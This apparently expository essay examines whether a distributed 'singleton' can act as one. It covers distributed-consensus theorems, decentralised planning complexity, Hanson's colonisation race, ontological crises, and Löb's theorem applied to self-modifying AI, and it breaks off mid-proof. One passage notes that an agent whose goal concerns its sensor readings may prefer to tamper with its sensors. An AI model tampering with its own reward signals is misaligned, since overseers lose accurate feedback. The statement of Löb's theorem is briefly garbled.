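Halpern and Moses proved that whenever the generals attack together without fail, the attack is common knowledge between them. They also proved that if any message can get lost, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so in complete silence. (If everybody shares one clock, it is common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.)

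Even reliable links may not be enough for common knowledge. Suppose a message between two robots arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and both robots know this. The sender must wait a second to be sure the message has arrived. The receiver can't tell which delay it had, so it must wait a second after receiving the message to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of knowing that the other knows takes more time, and common knowledge needs infinitely many levels. This happens because the delay is uncertain. If the message always took exactly one second, or exactly ten years, its arrival would be common knowledge as soon as that time had passed.

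Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge for less reliable links:

| What the links guarantee | Strongest shared knowledge a message can create |
|---|---|
| Nothing: any message may get lost | None of the forms below |
| Every message arrives eventually | Everyone will know at some time, and will know that everyone will |
| Every message arrives within a known window | The same, with everyone learning within that window |
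| The delay is exact, or it has a limit and all parts share a perfect clock | Full common knowledge |

No real communication link or clock is perfectly exact, so strictly speaking, people and machines never gain new common knowledge by communicating. They coordinate anyway, mostly because few tasks require them to act at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses add that the parts of a system can safely act as if they had common knowledge when nothing they will ever observe could contradict it. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a revised definition of common knowledge that still works in changing situations where the traditional kind never arises.

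A singleton's designers could also supply common knowledge in advance. If the copying process gives every copy the same goals and plan before it departs, the copies don't need messages to establish that common knowledge later. The generals' problem arises partly because they try to agree on a plan after they have already camped apart.

### One part that may have crashed

Most joint decisions don't have to be simultaneous, but the parts do have to reach the same decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that in their model, no procedure guarantees that the parts ever decide between two options. At most one part may crash, and the rest can't tell whether it has crashed or is only slow. Every message arrives exactly once, but it may take any length of time. The parts have no clocks they can compare, and they follow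 fixed rules without randomness.

In this outline of the proof, a situation is open if the parts could still reach either decision, and settled if only one remains possible.

1. Some starting situation is open. Suppose that five parts each begin with a vote of 0 or 1, and that a unanimous vote always wins. Go from all 0s to all 1s by changing one vote at a time. If every start were settled, the result would flip somewhere between two starts that differ in a single part's vote. But that part might crash before it sends anything, and the other four would then see no difference between the two starts and would have to decide the same way in both.
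2. An open situation can stay open while any waiting message gets delivered. If it couldn't, there would be a moment when the decision depended on which of two events came first. If the events happen to different parts, their order makes no difference to where things end up. If they happen to the same part, only that part knows the order, and it might crash before telling anyone.
3. The network can therefore deliver the oldest message, keep the situation open, and do the same again forever.

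No computer actually crashes in the endless run that this produces. The possibility of a crash is enough, because the other computers must always be ready to continue without the missing one.

The theorem allows procedures that never produce two conflicting decisions, but it rules out a guarantee that they will finish. Fischer and colleagues warned that it doesn't show that such problems are unsolvable in practice.

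Randomness is one way around this limit. In a simplified version of a method that Michael Ben-Or published in 1983, parts that find no clear majority toss coins and vote again. With five parts, all five coins match one time in sixteen, so agreement takes about sixteen rounds on average. The chance that the parts are still undecided after 200 rounds is about one in 400,000, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue.

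The other way is to put a limit on delay. If any working part would answer within a year, a part that has been silent for longer has crashed. But if the limit is wrong, two halves of a singleton could each conclude that the other has crashed and start acting independently. The lecture notes *Impossibility of asynchronous agreement* use this case to show that when messages can take any length of time, no procedure can tolerate the loss of half the parts. Engineers therefore usually require more than half of the parts to approve a decision. Any two majorities share at least one member, which would notice if they approved conflicting decisions. Paxos, a widely used procedure by Leslie Lamport, relies on this. If its time limits are wrong, it may stop making decisions, but it doesn't split into groups that make conflicting ones.

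A singleton with five centres could thus lose any two of them and continue, though it would sometimes decide late.

### Three parts and a traitor

So far, every working part has sent accurate messages. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers parts that may send false ones. In its scenario, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. A part can count as a traitor without having bad motives, as when a damaged sensor reports "hot" to one neighbour and "cold" to another.

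Suppose there are only three parts, a commander and two lieutenants called Ann and Ben, and one of the three is a traitor. Consider three cases:

1. The commander is loyal and orders both to attack. Ben is the traitor, and tells Ann that his order was to retreat. Ann must attack.
2. The commander is loyal and orders both to retreat. Ann is the traitor, and tells Ben that her order was to attack. Ben must retreat.
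3. The commander is the traitor. He orders Ann to attack and Ben to retreat, and they truthfully tell each other so.

In the third case, both lieutenants are loyal, but Ann attacks because she hears exactly what she hears in the first case, and Ben retreats because he hears exactly what he hears in the second. More conversation wouldn't help, because the traitor in each of the first two cases can keep up the pretence.

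A third lieutenant solves the problem. The lieutenants tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If a lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one that may be false. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants compare the same three orders and reach the same result. In general, without signatures, tolerating *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 parts.

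If the parts can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, three parts can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. Ben can't fake a signed order to retreat, and if the commander signs two different orders, the others can catch him by comparing them. Copies of one mind would each need their own secret key, because a traitor with a shared key could sign for everyone.

A singleton that inspects its parts well can meet this bound easily. In the earlier example of selection inside a singleton, the altered share settled at around one in ten billion, or about a hundred traitors among a trillion parts. Outvoting them would take only 301 parts. Time may be a bigger problem. Any procedure without randomness that withstands *f* traitors needs *f* + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case. For a hundred traitors that is 101 rounds, which would take about a thousand years between centres ten light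 years apart. The centres could save time by using random methods, or by having a small, carefully inspected committee make the decisions.

### When Earth and Mars lose contact

The majority rule doesn't help when two equal parts lose contact with each other. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks. Suppose a singleton has a centre on each planet, and both centres must follow the same instruction about a passing comet. The current instruction is to leave the comet alone.

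During the blackout, Earth changes the instruction to "divert" and confirms the change. A crew near Mars then asks its centre what to do. The centre has received nothing from Earth, so it cannot distinguish this case from one in which Earth changed nothing. If it answers, it must give the old instruction, "leave". Earth and Mars can avoid contradicting each other only if Earth refuses to confirm the change or Mars refuses to answer.

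Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* that no system can be both consistent and available when links can fail. Consistent means that every answer reflects the latest completed change, and available means that every working part answers every request. Giving the parts clocks doesn't remove the conflict.

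A weaker version of the problem remains when the link works. Suppose Earth confirms a change *w* minutes after making it, and Mars takes *r* minutes to answer a question. If somebody on Mars asks as soon as Earth confirms, the news has had *w* + *r* minutes to arrive by the time Mars answers. The answer can be right only if *w* + *r* is at least the one-way delay, however the wait is divided between the two planets.

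They can, however, choose a different compromise for each kind of decision. One planet could have sole charge of comets. If they share 100 tonnes of fuel, they could agree beforehand that during a blackout Earth may spend up to 60 tonnes and Mars up to 40. Neither then has to consult the other to avoid overspending, though Mars may run short while Earth has fuel left. Ricciardi (1995), in *Dissecting Distributed Coordination*, found that many coordination problems can be solved even in divided systems if the rules exempt some parts from acting jointly.

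This theorem matters more for a singleton than the others do, because neither randomness nor inspection can overcome it. During a long communications blackout, the singleton's parts must either wait or risk acting on different versions of the plan, except on decisions they divided up in advance.

### Tasks that need no coordination

Some tasks don't force this choice. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains how to identify them. Under the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), separate machines can do a task consistently without coordination if and only if the task is monotonic. A task is monotonic if new information can add to its earlier conclusions but never overturn them. Formally, if a set of inputs *S* is contained in a set *T*, then the outputs *P*(*S*) are contained in *P*(*T*).

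Two database tasks show the difference. A deadlock occurs when one transaction is waiting for another, which is waiting for the first. A machine that finds such a loop can report it immediately, because no later information will make the loop disappear. But before a machine deletes an unused object, it must make sure that no other machine refers to it. This requires complete information from the other machines, and it can confirm that it has this only by coordinating with all of them.

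Similarly, each of a singleton's telescopes could announce a dangerous comet as soon as it saw one, but none could announce alone that there were no dangerous comets. "Without coordination" here means that the telescopes still have to share what they see, but none has to wait for the others' permission or for a complete set of reports.

Designers can sometimes make a task monotonic. Amazon's shopping cart keeps one growing list of the items a customer adds and another of those she removes, so copies of the cart on different machines end up the same whatever order her requests arrive in. Only the checkout needs coordination, and Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a way to avoid it even there. The customer's browser sends a list of all her earlier requests, and each machine waits until it has received them all. One database that avoids coordination ran more than a hundred times faster than its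 competitors, some of which spent up to 90% of their time waiting for coordination.

The original proof covered only certain database queries, although people quoted the theorem as a general rule. In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) extends the theorem to tasks that allow several acceptable outcomes, and concludes that coordination is for commitments, meaning decisions that permanently rule something out. In an election with three voters, an official who has received two votes for the same candidate can announce the winner without waiting for the third. If the first two votes are split, she can report that there is no winner so far. But if she closes the polls then, she rules out both possible victories, and every other official has to respect this. Hellerstein also shows that consistency and availability conflict only for tasks that fail a generalised test of monotonicity.

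Whether a task needs coordination also depends on what the parts know. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) shows that some non-monotonic tasks need no coordination if a part can tell on its own that certain facts don't exist. For example, a telescope with sole responsibility for one patch of sky can declare that patch empty. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) finds that the "only if" half of the theorem fails when machines work in step and broadcast their messages.

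A singleton could therefore explore, record and warn without coordination, but would need it to decide which of two stars gets the only ship.

### A bound for agents who disagree

Anand (2025), in *Coordination Requires Simplification*, argues for a more general limit: large groups can't coordinate accurately on several goals, and so settle for simple compromises that everybody can find. Eight diners who try to split a bill fairly give up and divide it equally. The paper presents this as an extension of the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, but the principle serves mainly as background. The bound itself comes from counting the bits that agents must exchange:

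*L* ≥ *NK* log₂ *K* (1 − ρ) + [*N*(*N* − 1)/2] × [*d*(*d* + 3)/2] × log₂(1/ε).

Here *N* is the number of agents, *K* the size of each agent's model of the world in bits, ρ the overlap between the models, *d* the number of possibly conflicting objectives, and ε the precision of the agreement. The second term charges every pair of agents for telling each other how they weigh the objectives. With 100 agents, two objectives and a precision of 0.01, it comes to about 164,000 bits. (Anand gives 76,000, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

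This term grows with the square of *N* because it counts every pair of agents, but the agents don't have to talk in pairs. If each published its objectives once for all to read, they would write only about 3,300 bits. Anand objects that a centre collecting these reports could fail, and that backing it up would make the communication grow with the square of *N* again. That would happen only if the number of spare centres had to grow in proportion to the number of agents, because a fixed number of spares multiplies the communication by a fixed amount.

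Anand also calculates that a hierarchy lowers the exponent from 2 to 4/3, so a million agents need about 100 million pairwise exchanges instead of 500 billion. But the hierarchy loses detail, like the earlier one of workers and managers, so Anand doesn't count this as complete coordination.

The argument is weakest for copies with one goal. Anand assumes that even agents with nearly identical models must exchange everything to discover that they agree, but copies built from a checked master already know that they do. Another part relies on Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can combine people's rankings of three or more options and satisfy a few reasonable conditions. But copies that rank everything the same way have no differences to reconcile. The paper itself treats extreme overlap with a single objective as a special, simple case.

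The premises fit a federation much better, since its members want different things. But even for a federation, the paper supports a tendency to simplify more than a firm limit, and its proposed test is weak. Anand would consider the theory refuted if a large system with many objectives stayed stable without spending resources on coordination. Wikipedia counts as confirmation because its editors spend hours each week maintaining it, but almost any organisation would count for similar reasons.

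The free energy principle doesn't by itself lead to pessimism either. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same principle and derives approximate equilibria among agents with no central coordinator. An equilibrium can still be bad, like the one where the two workshops are stuck at quality 0.

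### The unity that remains

Together, the theorems rule out a singleton whose distant parts always act at the same instant, can always be certain of one another, and can always answer at once from a single up-to-date plan. A strong singleton in this sense is impossible. An imperfect link between the parts is enough to cause most of these limits, whether it is a light year long or runs between two rooms.

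High unity, as defined earlier, requires only that each part do what the whole would have it do, given what that part knows. The theorems don't rule out parts that share their goals permanently, or that eventually agree on a plan, provided that messages keep getting through and enough parts stay alive and honest. If a plan didn't count as one plan because it reached some parts late, then even the computers of a single bank wouldn't be following one plan.

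## How far can separated parts act as one without messages?

A small game shows what parts with exactly the same goal lose when they can no longer exchange messages. Two probes in different star systems each toss a fair coin, and each then reports whether the two coins differ. They score only if both reports are correct.

With one bit sent each way, they always succeed. Each probe tells the other how its coin landed, and both then know the answer.

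Without messages, the best plan succeeds half the time. Whatever a probe sees on its own coin, the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the probe's report has a 50% chance of being correct. Both reports can't be correct more often than either one is, so no plan can do better. The probes can reach 50% by agreeing beforehand to always report "same", which succeeds whenever the coins match.

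The agreement helps by making both probes right on the same occasions, though it can't make either one better informed. Probes that guessed independently would succeed only a quarter of the time. A one-way message adds nothing, because the sender still has to guess.

The game is unusually hard because the right report depends equally on both coins. If each probe only had to report its own coin, the probes would never need to communicate. Separation hurts a team's performance more when the right action for one part depends more on what another part has seen.

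### Planning for a team that can't talk

Computer scientists call the general version of this game a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every part gets its own observation and chooses an action. Together, the actions change the state of the world and earn a shared reward. A plan tells each part what to do after every sequence of observations it might receive. The problem is to determine whether any plan reaches a given average reward.

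Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compare this problem with planning for one agent. The comparison uses three classes of problem:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of their size. Planning for one agent who always sees the whole state of the world is in P.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning for one agent who sees only part of the state is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in this class. The known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.
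- NEXP contains problems whose solutions can be exponentially long, so that even checking one may take exponential time. Planning for two or more parts with separate observations is NEXP-complete. No method can solve such problems in the time allowed by P, and they probably take doubly exponential time.

For a problem of size 10, a quadratic method takes 100 steps, an exponential one about a thousand, and a doubly exponential one more than 10³⁰⁸.

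The proof turns a puzzle about tiling a floor into a planning problem. The floor is a square grid, and only certain types of tile may lie next to each other. The length of a side is written in binary, so about twenty digits can specify a floor with a trillion squares. Each of two parts is shown a random square and must name a type of tile for it. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares, or the wrong tile for the corner where the tiling starts. Neither knows which square the other has seen, so they can be certain of losing nothing only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole floor. Anyone who could always find the best plan could therefore solve the tiling puzzle, which is NEXP-complete.

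If the two parts could exchange messages, they would compare squares and pick two tiles that fit together, without considering the rest of the floor.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows that this holds in general. It defines a team as a group whose members share one goal and have no private ones. If messages are free, instant and always correct, telling the others everything is at least as good as any other policy, including silence and lies, because a member that knows more can always act as if it knew less. Every member then has the same information, and the team's planning problem is the same as that of a single agent that receives all the members' observations and chooses all their actions.

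| What the members can see | Free, instant messages | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole state | P | P |
| They see the whole state only between them | P | NEXP |
| Even between them, they see only part of it | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Nobody sees anything | NP | NP |

(NP means that solutions are quick to check.) Messages make no difference in the top row, where everyone already knows everything, or in the bottom row, where nobody has anything to report. They make an enormous difference in the rows between. The members have the same goal in every cell, so more loyalty can't move a team from the right-hand column to the left. Communication is therefore a condition of unity separate from having a shared goal.

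These results are about perfect plans for the worst cases, and an imperfect plan would often be enough for a singleton. Its parts could also usually share some of what they know, rather than all or nothing. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, study teams whose members decide what to share, with a penalty for sharing. This problem is also intractable in general, but they found much faster methods for some teams in which, whenever one member's action affects what another observes, the second also learns what the first knew.

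### One agent with old news

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) offers a way to treat a team with limited communication as one agent. The agent is an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the parts know in common. It gives each part a rule for turning local information into actions, because the right action may depend on something only that part has seen. Choosing the best rules is a problem for a single agent, and the solution is also the best plan for the team. Every part has the common information and can work out which rules the coordinator would choose, so the team doesn't need a real coordinator.

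This describes an interstellar singleton fairly well. If all news reaches every part within a hundred years, everything older than that is common information. The singleton is then one agent that sets policy based on news at least a hundred years old, and each part applies that policy to the newer information it has.

Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, use one model to cover the whole range from constant contact to none. Each part has a random waiting time before it can next share information, and the wait may depend on what the parts do. For example, an aircraft might leave a jammed area to report. If nobody has to wait, the team plans as one agent. If the wait never ends, the common information shrinks to what the parts knew when they separated, plus anything they can all observe.

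### A plan for every case

Parts that expect a long silence can agree on a plan before they separate, but the number of cases the plan must cover doubles with every yes-or-no observation. After *k* observations there are 2^*k* possible histories, which for *k* = 300 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

*Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) represents a plan as a tree that branches at each observation. A part that acts three times, with one yes-or-no observation between actions, needs a tree with 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 entries. If each entry can be one of two actions, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible trees. A part that acts ten times needs 1,023 entries and has about 10³⁰⁸ possible trees.

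With more than one part, the choices multiply. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general formula. If each of *n* parts has *A* actions and *O* possible observations, and acts *h* times, the number of joint plans is

*A*^[*n*(*O*^*h* − 1)/(*O* − 1)].

Identical parts are easier to plan for. If twelve parts each act twice, with two actions and two possible observations, each part has eight possible policy trees, and together they have 8¹², or about 69 billion, joint plans. In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, Karabulut and Braun (2026) count only how many parts follow each tree, which reduces the total to 50,388. This shortcut works when it makes no difference which part does what. Copies of one mind may be interchangeable, but if they live around different stars, it can still matter which copy does what. The shortcut also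 doesn't limit how fast each tree grows as the parts act more times.

A plan can be a general rule instead of a list. "Divert any comet that is about to hit an inhabited planet" covers an endless number of possible histories. The designers of a singleton would probably give each part the ability to plan for itself, so that it could work out what to do when the time came. That deals with the problem of storage, but it doesn't help the probes in the coin game, which can't beat 50% with a plan of any length.

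### Copies that predict each other

If every part carries the same planner, each can try to work out what the others will do. One proposal for keeping an interstellar civilisation united applies this idea to its leaders. Before a colony ship leaves, the colonists and those staying home exchange copies of their main decision-makers. When an issue affects both sides, each can ask the copies it holds what the other would decide.

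The method is useful when the answer depends only on things both sides know. Suppose a problem that nobody foresaw before departure has two equally good solutions, and both sides must pick the same one. Identical copies that reason the same way from the same information will do so. The two sides can also come to share new information without sending messages. For example, home and the colony will both eventually see the same supernova, and each can calculate when the other will see it.

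The prediction fails when the separated parts have seen different evidence. The colonists can use a copy to predict what home would do if it knew what they know. But home's actual choices depend on what it has seen since the ship left, which the copy hasn't seen. In the coin game, even a perfect copy of the other probe is useless, because somebody would have to tell it how the other coin landed.

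Suppose home and the colony must each send half of a machine to one of two stars, Red or Blue. The machine is worth 100 at the better star, 80 at the other, and nothing if the halves go to different stars. At first, both stars look equally promising. Then each side independently makes an observation that identifies the better star 90% of the time.

| Policy | Better star | Worse star | Halves apart | Average value |
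|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side follows its own observation | 81% | 1% | 18% | 81.8 |
| Both choose Red whatever they see | 50% | 50% | 0% | 90 |
| They exchange observations, and choose Red if these conflict | 90% | 10% | 0% | 98 |

Without messages, two perfectly rational copies should both ignore what they have seen so that they stay united. If the worse star were worth only 50, each copy should instead follow its own observation, even though the two will sometimes end up apart.

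The proposal includes two possible remedies for the fact that experience will change the people whom the copies represent. The two sides might share what they have learned and make new copies every so often, perhaps once in a million years, or they might freeze their leaders' values and methods in a constitution. Making new copies requires communication, which limits how far apart the two sides can be. A frozen constitution avoids that limit, but the civilisation would have to give up much of its freedom to change its mind. Even then, the copies would be right only about home's values and would still not know its latest evidence.

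### A code with nobody in charge

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could arise without a centre, from a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents follow the code, the rest have a selfish reason to join. He adds that followers must be able to monitor and enforce compliance, and that the code must prescribe enough to make the whole world act in a coordinated, goal-directed way.

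How good must the monitoring be? Suppose that obeying the code costs an agent *c*, and that it would gain *b* if everyone it dealt with treated it as a follower. A share *p* of agents follow the code, and they catch a cheat who poses as a follower with probability *q*. An honest follower then gets *pb* − *c*, while a cheat gets *pb*(1 − *q*). Honesty pays if

*q* ≥ *c*/(*pb*).

If *b* is five times *c*, honesty pays only if followers catch every cheat when a fifth of agents obey the code, half of the cheats when two fifths obey, and a fifth of them when everyone does. With fewer than a fifth obeying, even perfect monitoring won't make honesty pay, so some early followers have to obey because they believe in the code. Somebody also has to watch the enforcers, because a follower who quietly trades with known cheats makes cheating more attractive.

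Most of this monitoring can be local. An agent only has to know how its own neighbours behave, so a code needs much less communication than a common plan. It also achieves less, because a code can forbid theft everywhere but would have to be very detailed to decide which of two deserving colonies should get the last ship. In practice, a code would probably produce a weak singleton.

A code of this kind cannot constrain agents who need nothing from their neighbours. Colonists heading into empty space may never again meet anyone who could reward or punish them.

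### What would keep colonists from racing?

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models how such colonists would behave if nothing kept them acting as one. A colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, and then launches seeds towards other oases. Hanson assumes that the colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony acts on its own values, and that whoever reaches an unclaimed oasis first keeps it. Given enough time, the fastest colonists come to dominate the frontier, whatever the majority wanted at the start.

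Small differences are enough. If each hop covers 10 light years and takes 20 years, colonists who spend 100 years at each star before moving on will travel about 83,000 light years in a million years. Those who spend 90 years at each star will be about 7,600 light years ahead of them, and will have had first choice of every star on the way.

The race also determines how colonists use their resources. If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey, it leaves *N*/*A* successors on average. As long as this number is above 1, some colonists can launch slightly earlier or fly slightly faster and lose more seeds without dying out. They pull ahead, so the frontier speeds up until *N*/*A* falls to 1, a process Hanson compares to a wildfire. At that point a colony might launch a thousand seeds and expect to lose 999 of them.

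In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will describe at least 5% of our descendants fairly well. He also describes an extreme case in which the race would not happen. A strong central government would have to ensure for a million years that all colonists had nearly the same personality, and each colonist would have to prevent deviation in its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self.

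The government could not do this by threats alone. While home is still growing or inventing quickly, it can send better ships to overtake deviants. Once everyone has the same technology and it has stopped improving, colonists with a long lead are out of reach. In an email to Wei Dai, a cryptographer, Hanson (1998, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*) estimated that the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai thought the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area.

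Colonists of common origin might avoid racing one another even without any communication, but they would have to keep several things fixed, including their goals. They must care about how the stars are used, not about who gets there first.

They would also need to keep to a rule for dividing up the stars. For example, each ship could get a cone of sky, and its descendants narrower cones inside it. No two ships would then aim for the same star, and they could manage this without sending messages. The rule should also cover what happens if a ship fails, and the neighbours would need some way to notice the failure.

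Finally, each colony must expect the others to keep to the rule. Suppose that the region between two colonies is worth 100 if both settle it slowly and 70 if either races. If one of the colonies has developed other goals, it will race and use everything it wins for something worthless. A loyal colony that stays slow then loses the whole region, but by racing it could save half of what remains, worth 35. If the chance that the neighbour has changed is *p*, and a loyal neighbour would stay slow, restraint is better when

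100(1 − *p*) > 70(1 − *p*) + 35*p*,

or when *p* is below about 46%. Colonies that share a goal can therefore tolerate a lot of doubt about each other. But if each expects even a loyal neighbour to race as a precaution, restraint saves nothing, and both will race. This is the same trap as the one that kept the two workshops at quality 0. Doubts also add up. If 31 colonies border the region, and each has an independent 2% chance of having changed, the chance that at least one has is already above 46%.

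Hanson told Dai later that week that regions which coordinated internally would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Dai suggested that they might race only at their borders and leave the interior alone, but Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long. In his 2008 essay, Hanson also wrote that a very intense race could favour cooperation within "threads" of colonists who keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same star.

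One disloyal lineage could thus force everyone in its path to race, but it would not necessarily control the future. Loyal colonists could race just as hard and put the stars to better use later. Instructions for what to do afterwards would add almost no weight to a ship. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Everyone would still lose the resources burned along the way, and the loyal colonists would have to remember their original goals after billions of years of doing nothing but race.

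## Can a singleton keep its goals while it learns and changes itself?

To stay loyal for billions of years, a colony must not only remember its goals but also understand what they mean in a world their authors never saw, and pass them on to successors that may be much smarter than itself. Palladium argues that no agent can do this, even one without factions.

One of the essay's arguments is that success undermines the concepts an agent uses to state its values. Americans in the eighteenth century valued liberty and had a fairly clear idea of what it was, but according to the essay, the concept's own success has since made it ambiguous, futile or even harmful. People cope by letting their values change, but an AI that governs the world on somebody's behalf isn't supposed to do that. The essay also argues that every value system will eventually reach its limits because it is a simplified model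 of reality.

The other argument draws on Gödel's theorems and related results, which Palladium takes as a sign that no consistent system can fully model its own consequences.

### A corridor with an extra cell

An agent's ontology is its model of what the world consists of. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, the new model may not include atoms, and then the agent can't tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

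He proposes to translate the goal by matching each state in the new model to states in the old one. If φ(*r*|*s*) is the weight with which new state *s* matches old state *r*, the value of the new state is

*U*_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*r*|*s*) *U*_old(*r*),

where the sum runs over all the old states. To find the weights, a program looks for a pair of translations, from new to old and back, that let each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

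De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells. In the best translation the program found, the new end cells match the old ones, the new second cell matches the old second, and the new fourth matches the old third. The new middle cell is about half the old second cell and half the old third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

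A slightly different goal gives a less satisfying result. Suppose the agent wanted to stand in the second cell from the left. In the old corridor, this was also the cell two steps from the right end, so the old goal didn't distinguish between the two descriptions. In the new corridor, they refer to different cells. The translation gives the second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5, but if the designer chose the old cell because it was two steps from a door at the right end, the middle cell is the correct one.

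The translation depends only on what the models predict, which may leave out something that matters. For example, de Blanc's method would tend to match a computer program that behaves exactly like a person to "person", whether or not the program feels anything. He admits that the method is ad hoc, works only for models with finitely many states and takes too long for large ones. Starting from random guesses, his program got stuck on different translations, and he kept the best of ten runs. Two distant copies of one mind could therefore start with the same goal, make the same discovery and end up with different goals, unless they used the same random numbers or waited for one centre to do the translating.

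An agent can avoid these crises if its goal is about its own sensor readings, which stay the same when its model changes. But then it may prefer to tamper with its sensors.

So de Blanc's work supports Palladium to some extent, since a goal stated in an old model need not have a unique meaning in a new one. But that doesn't show that the meaning usually gets lost. A better model has to explain why the old one worked, so old concepts tend to survive in the conditions where people used them. For example, physicists could still measure temperature with a thermometer after they adopted quantum mechanics. The difficult cases lie outside those conditions, and a singleton has some control over how quickly it reaches them. If it doesn't know whether its goal of protecting people extends to emulated brains, it can put off making any, because it has no rivals to pressure it into acting sooner, as a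 country might.

### Why a reasoner can't vouch for itself

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, applies to any formal system *S* that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write □φ for the claim that *S* contains a proof of φ. According to the theorem, if *S* proves

□φ → φ

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system *S* that includes basic arithmetic proves "if φ is provable in *S*, then φ is true", then *S* proves φ itself. So *S* can guarantee that a proof of φ would be right only if it can already prove φ.

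This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *S* proves □φ → φ, and add to *S* the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can then prove that *S* can't prove φ. If *S* can't prove φ, adding the assumption that φ is false creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent. This means that the assumption that φ is false contradicts *S*, so *S* proves φ.

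In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff showed why this is awkward for an agent that wants to build a successor. They study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles that repeat across a floor. Suppose a parent takes an action only if it can prove in *S* that the action serves its goal, and it wants to build a child that follows the same rule.

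1. The child will face situations that the parent can't foresee, so the parent can't check each of its actions in advance.
2. The parent does know that if the child takes some action *b*, the child will have found a proof in *S* that *b* is good.
3. To conclude that *b* really will be good, the parent has to get from "*S* proves that *b* is good" to "*b* is good".
4. By Löb's theorem, *S* can supply this step only if it already proves that *b* is good. The parent would have to do the child's thinking for it, and then there would be little point in having a child.

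The same obstacle stands between an agent today and the same agent tomorrow.

An AI can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each successor then needs a weaker system than the last, so an AI that starts with a hundred levels runs out after a hundred generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle, but thought that these only partly solved the underlying problem.

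The failure of this research programme doesn't show that a stable agent is impossible, though Palladium treats it as evidence of that. The theorem shows only that the parent lacks a certain proof. If *S* is reliable, every child will act on true conclusions, whether or not the parent could prove it beforehand. Similarly, mathematicians can't prove within arithmetic that arithmetic is consistent, but they have used it for a very long time without running into a contradiction. The failure of a small group of researchers to find a proof of stability is also weak evidence that none exists, and weaker evidence still that agents are unstable.

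### The same theorem as a basis for cooperation

Palladium mentions the hope that a divided agent could be held together if two AIs read each other's source code and each proved that the other would cooperate. Löb's theorem makes this scheme work, but Palladium argues that any attempt to build it runs into the limits of self-reference, and names the theorem as one of them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that see each other's code before they choose. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then defect against a program that differed by a single comma. It could instead simulate the other player, but if both do this, neither ever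 finishes.

FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection would each be consistent with what the programs expect of each other. In fact they cooperate, and the proof is short. Let *A* mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* mean "the second FairBot cooperates".

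1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*, so □*A* → *B*. In the same way, □*B* → *A*.
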